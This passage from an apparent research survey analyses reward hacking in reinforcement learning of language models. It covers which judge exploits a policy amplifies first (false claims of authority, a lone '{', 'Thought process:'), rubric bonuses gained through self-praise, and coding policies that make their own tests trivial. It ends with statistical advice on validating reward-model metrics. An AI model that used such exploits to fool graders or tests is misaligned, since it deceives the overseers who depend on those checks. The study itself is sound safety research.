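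| Empty explanation: "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The judge is more likely to accept the empty explanation, but the policy writes the claim of authority almost four times as often. The claim of authority therefore earns more than twice as many rewards at first, and it was the pattern the policy exploited from step 60.

### How the study worked

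Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the policy, with seven judges and 14 kinds of exploit, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. The policy almost never wrote these exploits by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary responses matched one.

They therefore seeded the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each pattern. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies, so every pattern appeared once at each percentage, whatever its false-positive rate.

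The researchers then trained each policy with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. An answer checker provided the gold signal. For each pattern, the researchers measured the share of test responses that followed the pattern and were wrong but passed the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited when this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

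Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four judges, each with hard and easy prompts and three starting policies. Nine more used three other judges on hard prompts, and three control runs used a policy without seeded patterns.

### What predicted the first exploit

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how often each measure ranked the first exploited pattern highest. It also gives each measure's ROC AUC, which is the chance that the measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. The AUC is calculated over all the patterns in the 24 runs with the first four judges.

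| Measure | First exploit ranked highest | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate already has a high ROC AUC because it rules out the many patterns that a judge hardly ever accepts. Exposure is most useful for choosing among the rest. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. However, the 12 runs used only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests.

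A judge's accuracy is the same for every pattern within a run, so it can't rank them. Lyu and colleagues tested whether less accurate judges were at greater risk. The ROC AUC below 0.5 means that this prediction did worse than chance, though four judges are too few to establish a trend. The two judges that Huang and colleagues had compared differed in the same direction as before. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's own answers (97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the original), but on hard prompts the policy exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

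A verifier can be accurate without having this weakness. xVerify-0.5B-I, which gives its verdict without reasoning first, was 98.5% accurate. It accepted each of the 14 exploits on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. An exposure of 1.9 was sometimes enough for the policy to exploit a pattern on these prompts. On easy prompts, which the original policy had solved five to seven times, the policy did not exploit even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4.

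Lyu and colleagues explain this by GRPO's use of each group's mean and standard deviation to normalize rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses to a prompt, each accepted response gets a normalized reward, or advantage, of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

GRPO gives an advantage of 2.47 to an exploit that is the only accepted response in a group of eight. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response gets 0.54. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about one response in five on hard prompts and nearly two in three on easy ones. An accepted exploit's advantage was therefore about 2.6 times as large on hard prompts as on easy ones. Without the division by the standard deviation, which some versions of GRPO omit, the ratio would still be about 2.2.

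Rejected exploits matter too. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. The claim of authority, with a false-positive rate of 61%, does far better than the average response on hard prompts, but no better than average on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues capture this with a second score:

propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

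where q is now the share of all the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. This score had a ROC AUC of 0.993 and also ranked the first exploit highest in all 12 runs. The hard and easy prompts came partly from different collections of problems, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Predictions made before training

In ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. Four of these runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern blocked by a rule, as if a developer had fixed that flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all responses, so the pattern had little advantage. Blocking the first pattern that the policy had exploited delayed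 exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy found another.

The other six runs used policies with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure predicted a different order from either the false-positive rate or propensity. Exposure predicted the order correctly in all six runs, and each exploit appeared within the predicted range of steps. The researchers had excluded pairs whose predicted order was uncertain, so these runs do not test exposure on such pairs.

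Exposure predicts the first exploit but not the ones that replace it. In two of the six runs, the policy first exploited "{", which the judge accepted 69% of the time, and by step 300 had switched to "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time. Once "{" filled most groups, it was no better than average, but "Thought process:" was still better than average. In all six runs that had a later exploit, including the main and blocked runs, the later exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the first. A pattern with a higher rate does not always take over, however. In the run with the two patterns in the exposure table, the empty explanation never did, because the policy had stopped writing it.

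### How far the results reach

The study covers one small policy, known exploits and judges that answer only yes or no. The seeding also made the exploits far more common than they would naturally be, and the policy exploited nothing in the three control runs. The results are therefore good evidence about which available exploit a policy will amplify first, but weak evidence about how long the policy would take to find a rare one.

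In the main runs, the time until exploitation was roughly proportional to 1/exposure. If the policy's natural exploits all followed one pattern that the judge always accepted, this rule would predict exploitation after about 11,000 steps. But if a pattern's share of responses grows exponentially once the policy starts to write it, a much lower starting share adds to the waiting time instead of multiplying it. The 14 exploits in the main runs are not enough to show which explanation is right. Their timing had a correlation of −0.84 with exposure and 0.73 with an estimate based on exponential growth.

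Rare patterns are also hard to measure. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples from each starting policy on each set of prompts, enough to show that a pattern missing from all of them had an exposure of at most 0.19. For rarer exploits, the research group EleutherAI uses importance sampling, which makes the exploits more common and then corrects for the change, but the group's estimates early in training were too low by orders of magnitude.

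### Rewards based on rubrics

In Lyu and colleagues' study, an exploit replaces the answer, but in open-ended tasks it is often added to a genuine answer, for example as a sentence of self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each response against a rubric (a list of grading criteria), and a second judge added 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with four such features on each of two datasets.

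The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The table shows when exploitation began and how the feature related to quality in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
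| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical questions | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |

The policy found a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good responses, probably because training rewarded both together. The rank correlation between odds ratio and starting step is −0.83, which is not significant at the 5% level with only six runs (the threshold is about −0.89). In the other two settings, blessings in instruction following and a fixed format in medical answers, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare there, which fits the idea of exposure.

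They also distinguish finding a bias from exploiting it fully. When they prompted the policy directly for each feature, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. After exploitation began, the format spread much more slowly than the other features, whatever the size of the bonus.

### Coding tasks

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with built-in loopholes. In one version, the policy could write its own test function and pass by making the test trivial. They noted the first training step at which at least half the responses used the loophole. A policy that used it more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. Even with the same starting policy, the timing depended on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt.

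Sampling more responses per prompt generally made exploitation start earlier, as the exposure formula suggests. Starting with easy problems also tended to make it start earlier, which is harder to explain because exploits earn a larger advantage on hard problems, and those then come later. Deng and colleagues suggest that grouping the hard problems together leaves few correct answers to compete with the exploits.

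They built a simulator that tracks the chances of a correct answer, an exploit or some other response to each prompt. It learns from past runs how a reward on one prompt changes responses to the others, an effect that exposure does not measure. After learning from ten runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, the simulator predicted the median step at which a 4-billion-parameter policy would reach this point under eight new training setups, with a relative error of 11.3%. Estimating that step from five real runs of each setup gave an error of 23.5%. But the simulator needs example runs on the same prompts in which the policy exploits the loophole, whereas exposure needs only samples from the starting policy and a test of the judge.

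### Exposure for numerical scores

A reward model that gives numerical scores has no false-positive rate unless someone chooses a cutoff. A natural replacement is the growth rate from Shang and colleagues' simplified model, applied to a whole pattern instead of a single response:

initial push = propensity × (pattern's average score − policy's average score).

When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, dividing this by the standard deviation of the scores gives Lyu and colleagues' second score. The extension to other scores is still a hypothesis because their experiments used only yes-or-no judges.

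The training method can change which pattern spreads first. Suppose ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Pattern A makes up 1% of responses and scores 1 point above average, while pattern B makes up 0.1% and scores 15 points above. Without normalization, as in RLOO, the initial push toward a pattern (its frequency times its average advantage) is 0.010 for A and 0.015 for B. In GRPO with groups of eight, a response's advantage can't exceed 2.47, however high its score. The push is then about 0.015 for A and 0.0025 for B, so A should spread first.

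Many features, such as length, vary by degree. For these, the covariance between the feature and the score over the policy's responses can replace the initial push. The two are equal for a feature that is either present or absent. If each response's probability grows at a rate proportional to that probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average, the feature's average changes at a rate proportional to its covariance with the score. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this general form for reinforcement learning, with an added term through which a reward for one response also affects similar ones.

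Covariance also explains the link to quality that Wang and colleagues found. Suppose 5% of responses contain self-praise, which earns a bonus of 0.5, but these responses otherwise score 0.3 lower than the rest. The covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.0095, so self-praise should slowly become more common. If these responses otherwise scored 0.6 lower, the covariance would be negative, and training would initially make self-praise less common despite the bonus.

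The responses and scores from a best-of-n test are enough to calculate these covariances, at least for features common enough to appear in the sample. Telling harmful features from useful ones still requires a gold signal, because correct reasoning should also have a positive covariance with the score.

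## How can a metric be validated against trained policies?

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before training and then used them to test exposure. Most other metrics for reward models are supported only by a correlation. To find this correlation, researchers train one policy against each of several reward models, measure how good the policies are, and check whether the reward models that scored better on the metric produced better policies.

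Each reward model supplies one data point in such a study. More test pairs or human votes make each point more precise but don't add points. Reusing the same reward models in different combinations also adds little, so the 90 proxy–gold pairs that Wen and colleagues built from ten reward models amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests.

### PPE's experiment with human voters

Frick and colleagues validated PPE by having people vote on the trained policies. They picked nine popular, general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all 128,000 responses. For each prompt, each reward model's top-scoring response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn position in that model's ranking. The position was the same for all nine models.

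They then trained a copy of the Llama model on each of the nine datasets, using DPO with identical settings. The policies therefore differed only because the reward models had ranked the same responses differently, and the size of the margins did not affect training.

For six days in September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models without seeing their names. The 12,190 votes gave each model an Arena score, which works like a chess rating.

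| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (the starting policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
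| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine policies scored no better than the model they started from. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means it would win about 56% of votes between the two.

PPE's best measures correlated at 0.77 with the policies' results, and accuracy on human votes was the best kind of measure. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

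A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted its policy's results better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues split the human votes into six categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and standardized the scores within each. A reward model that is 0.5 standard deviations above average in five categories and 1.5 below in the sixth has an average of +0.17 but a minimum of −1.5. Giving more weight to the lowest scores raised the correlation with policy results for nearly every measure. For accuracy, the correlation rose from 0.77 to a peak of 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That explanation is plausible, but the rise for accuracy is tiny given that only nine reward models were tested, and all the measures come from the same votes.

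The result also depends heavily on two related reward models, the Athene models, which some of PPE's researchers helped develop. In the published scores, the correlation between Arena score and accuracy on all the human votes is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without these two models.

Adding nine more reward models would improve the study much more than collecting another 12,000 votes. The nine Arena scores have a standard deviation of about 17, and each has a standard error of about 5, so random error in the votes would lower a correlation by only about 4%.

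### How uncertain is a correlation?

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ × log[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of reward models. For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and its standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which converts back to correlations from 0.22 to 0.95. PPE's best measures could therefore be excellent predictors or poor ones.

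| Number of reward models | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.35 to 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| 17 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.57 to 0.88 |
| 113 | 0.68 to 0.84 |

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, which gives an interval of 0.82 to 0.91. But the formula for the interval assumes that the reward models are independent, and many share a base model, training data or developer. If the 113 carried as much information as 25 independent ones, the interval would be 0.72 to 0.94. Resampling whole families of reward models, instead of individual ones, gives an interval that better accounts for this dependence.

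Showing that one metric is better than another takes even more data. Suppose two metrics have true correlations of 0.77 and 0.50 with policy outcomes, and a correlation of 0.7 with each other. A study would need about 35 reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The p-values, 0.036 and 0.067, match a sample of nine reward models. With a sample that small, swapping two adjacent models in a benchmark's ranking can change the correlation by 0.067, which is the entire difference between the two benchmarks. The outcome measure is also narrow, because it scores the selected responses by their similarity to a counsellor's reference response.

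### Choosing the best of many metrics

An interval of 0.22 to 0.95 is still too favourable if the researchers calculated many correlations and reported the highest. Frick and colleagues compared five metrics on five benchmarks and seven metrics on seven categories of human votes, which makes 74 combinations.

If none of the metrics were related to policy outcomes, the highest of ten independent correlations across nine reward models would typically be about 0.55, and the highest of 74 about 0.75. PPE's metrics overlap a great deal, so they amount to far fewer than 74 independent attempts, and 0.77 is probably not due to chance alone. But the true correlation is likely to be lower, and the only reliable way to find out how much lower is to test the chosen metric on new reward models.

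The same problem arises when researchers try several ways of averaging categories, several outcome measures or several rules for excluding failed runs. Each choice may be reasonable, but researchers who choose after seeing the results tend to favour the version with the highest correlation.

### How the range of reward models changes the correlation

A correlation depends on how much the reward models differ. Suppose a metric has a correlation r with policy outcomes among all reward models, and a study includes only a subset whose scores have u times the full standard deviation. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation in the subset will be

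r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the correlation is 0.87, halving the spread among the reward models lowers it to 0.66, and quartering the spread lowers it to 0.40. The correlation falls even though the metric is unchanged, because similar reward models are harder to tell apart than good and bad ones.

Range restriction affects PPE's finding about RewardBench, because Frick and colleagues chose reward models that already had high RewardBench scores. Restriction alone can't make a positive correlation negative, but it can weaken the correlation enough for chance to reverse the sign. If the true correlation in this group were 0.2, a sample of nine would give a negative value about 30% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that RewardBench was of little use for choosing among its top-scoring models, but it doesn't show that a high score is harmful.

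Widening the range raises the correlation. If researchers double the spread by adding very good and very bad reward models, a correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.76. Malik and colleagues included deliberately bad reward models in their PPO runs, and *Reward Auditor* chose extremes. Both choices raise the correlation. A developer who has already rejected the bad candidates needs to know the correlation among those that remain.

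Policy outcomes can also stop improving visibly as the reward model improves. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies with PPO against four reward models. The reward models' RewardBench scores ranged from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policies' average scores ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8. Noise can change the ranking of policies with scores this close, and four reward models are too few to estimate a correlation.

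A single correlation summarizes the data badly when policy outcomes level off above some metric score. The metric could be excellent at identifying reward models that ruin a policy but useless for ranking the rest. A scatter plot shows where outcomes level off, and researchers can then report how well the metric works below and above that point.

### One collapsed policy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) reports a much larger difference between two metrics for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two responses. Ordinary accuracy checks only the choice. The paper's F-Score also requires the reasoning to match a reference explanation written by Gemini 3 Pro. For example, if the reference gives empathy as the reason a response is better, a reward model that chooses the same response for its bullet points gets no credit.

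One study trained Qwen3-8B with PPO against several reward models and averaged each policy's results on eight benchmarks. Across three sets of test pairs, the reward models' accuracy correlated with the policies' results at 0.22 to 0.38, while the F-Score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

Much of this contrast comes from one reward model, RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed during training while its reward kept rising. RRM-32B had an accuracy of 74.7% on the HelpSteer3 test pairs, close to the group average, but its F-Score of 30.6% was by far the lowest. The collapse therefore lowered the correlation for accuracy and raised the one for the F-Score. The table shows the correlations with and without RRM-32B. The second figure in each column excludes it and is calculated from the published scores of the other six models.

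| Test pairs | Accuracy, with and without RRM-32B | F-Score, with and without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38, 0.66 | 0.92, 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22, 0.65 | 0.96, 0.92 |

The F-Score still does better on all three, but with only six reward models, the remaining differences could easily be due to chance. Lai and colleagues also trained two of the six to give reasons that match Gemini's, so the study partly tests their training method along with their metric.

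A developer would want to predict the collapse, so it shouldn't be dismissed as an outlier. RRM-32B and the unmodified Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate, yet the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The F-Score separated the two, which is promising, but this is only one case. The next step would be to test it on several reward models whose policies collapse.

A low correlation also doesn't always lead to a bad choice. On HelpSteer3, the most accurate reward model and the one with the highest F-Score were the same, and it trained the best policy. A validation study should therefore also report the selection loss:

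selection loss = outcome of the best policy − outcome of the policy whose reward model the metric ranks first.

For both metrics, this loss was zero.

### When the correlation measure changes the conclusion

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* to test whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two competent answers to a question, only one of which addresses that user's stated needs. They validated the benchmark with six reward models, three each from the Skywork and InternLM2 families. They used each reward model to select the best of 16 responses from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and to train a copy of that policy with PPO. A larger language model then judged how well the answers met the users' needs.

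| Measure of agreement with the policies' ranking | Best-of-16 | PPO | Average for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0 |

The NDCG values look excellent, although the Spearman correlations for the same rankings look weak. The NDCG formula used here gives exponentially more credit to higher-ranked reward models. The best of the six is worth 63 points, the second 31, and the last 1. Even a completely reversed ranking would score 0.50.

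The benchmark correctly ranked the reward model InternLM2-7B first. A ranking with that model first and the other five in random order would average an NDCG of 0.94, slightly above both reported values. The high NDCG is therefore evidence only that the benchmark got the top model right, which a random ranking would do one time in six. InternLM2-1.8B, which scored lowest on the benchmark, produced the second-best results under both methods.

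The two older benchmarks in the comparison had NDCG values of 0.66 to 0.70, about what a random ranking would get. The new benchmark did better, but it had an advantage because the policies' results came from its own questions and user needs, whereas the older benchmarks used different questions.

Ma and colleagues present narrow confidence intervals as evidence that their rankings are robust. Each interval is for one reward model's accuracy on about 1,000 test pairs, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. The intervals show that the study measured the six accuracies precisely, but not whether the relationship would hold for a seventh reward model. With only six models, neither Spearman correlation is close to significant.

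### Choices in training the policies

**Tuning.** Giving every reward model the same settings is simple, but a fixed KL penalty is effectively weaker for a reward model with scores on a larger scale. Dividing each reward model's scores by their typical spread over the starting policy's responses removes this difference. Tuning the penalty separately for each reward model instead tests how good a policy it can produce with some care. Researchers should then give every reward model the same number of trials and choose the settings on prompts that they don't use for the final results.

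The best checkpoint's score shows what a developer could achieve by stopping training at the right time, but reporting only that score would have hidden most of the collapse under RRM-32B. The final checkpoint's score depends on the length of the run, so it is safer to publish both.

**Seeds.** Two runs with the same reward model can produce policies of different quality. If V is the variance between reward models and W is the variance between runs, averaging k runs per reward model gives

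measured correlation = true correlation × √[V / (V + W/k)].

Suppose V and W are equal and the true correlation is 0.80. The measured correlation would average about 0.57 with one run per reward model and 0.69 with three. But with a budget of 30 runs, 30 reward models with one run each are better than ten with three runs each, because the expected z is 3.3 standard errors above zero rather than 2.3. Repeating a few of the runs is enough to estimate W.

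The PPO results from Ma and colleagues suggest how large W can be. They trained without a KL penalty, and the policy for one Skywork reward model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions, up from about 0.15 before training, but 0.02 on questions about society, down from about 0.14. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of these changes the reward model caused.

The best reward model depends on which outcome researchers measure. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, different reward models came first on school mathematics problems and on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, and scores on some evaluations diverged as training continued. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the second-best policy on average was the worst of the six on IFBench, which tests precise instruction following. Researchers can reasonably use an average over many benchmarks as the main outcome if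 they choose the benchmarks and their weights in advance.

The metric, the training and the final evaluation should use different prompts, or the metric may look better than it is. For PPE, Frick and colleagues excluded the benchmark's MMLU-Pro and MATH prompts from training, but 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of Chatbot Arena votes as the human preference data. The result is good evidence for developers whose users resemble Chatbot Arena's, but weaker evidence for others. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on prompts similar to the training prompts predicted policy outcomes better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with those outcomes.

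PPE trained its policies with DPO on responses sampled in advance, which gives a policy little opportunity to find new exploits. Its results may therefore not apply to PPO or GRPO, as Frick and colleagues acknowledge. A study that uses one optimizer validates the metric only for that optimizer. Training a policy with a second optimizer for every reward model would double the number of training runs, but doing so for a third of the reward models would reveal a large disagreement between the optimizers' results.

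### A protocol

The following design would give a metric a much stronger test than any of these studies, at a cost of about 65 training runs.

1. Choose the metric from existing results, such as those published for PPE and RewardBench 2. All the reward models in the new study then count as held-out tests.
2. Collect 30 reward models from at least ten families, with no more than four from any one family. They should all be models that a developer might seriously consider. Deliberately bad ones can be included as a check, but not in the main correlation.
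3. Before training, publish the metric's score for every reward model, the predicted ranking, the main outcome and the rules for handling failed runs. A collapsed run should count as a bad outcome, not as missing data.
4. Train one policy per reward model with the same optimizer, rescaled scores and a fixed number of steps. Save checkpoints throughout.
5. Repeat six of the runs with two more seeds each, and another six with a weaker and a stronger KL penalty. These 24 runs show how much of the variation comes from chance and how much from the settings.
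6. Train policies against ten of the reward models with a second optimizer, preferably from a different starting policy. If the ranking changes, two or three further runs can show whether the optimizer or the policy is responsible.
7. Include simple comparisons. A metric should predict outcomes better than plain pairwise accuracy on the same prompts, and the policies should beat both the starting policy and one trained to maximize length.
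8. Report the Pearson and Spearman correlations, with intervals from resampling whole families, along with the selection loss and a scatter plot. Recalculate the correlations with each family left out in turn.

Thirty reward models are enough to show that a metric is useful, but barely enough to show that it is better than another good metric. To compare two metrics that perform similarly, researchers can focus on reward models that the two metrics rank very differently, as Lyu and colleagues did with pairs of exploits.

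A smaller study can still rule out a metric. If ten independent reward models give a correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.63, so the metric is unlikely to be a strong predictor under that training recipe.
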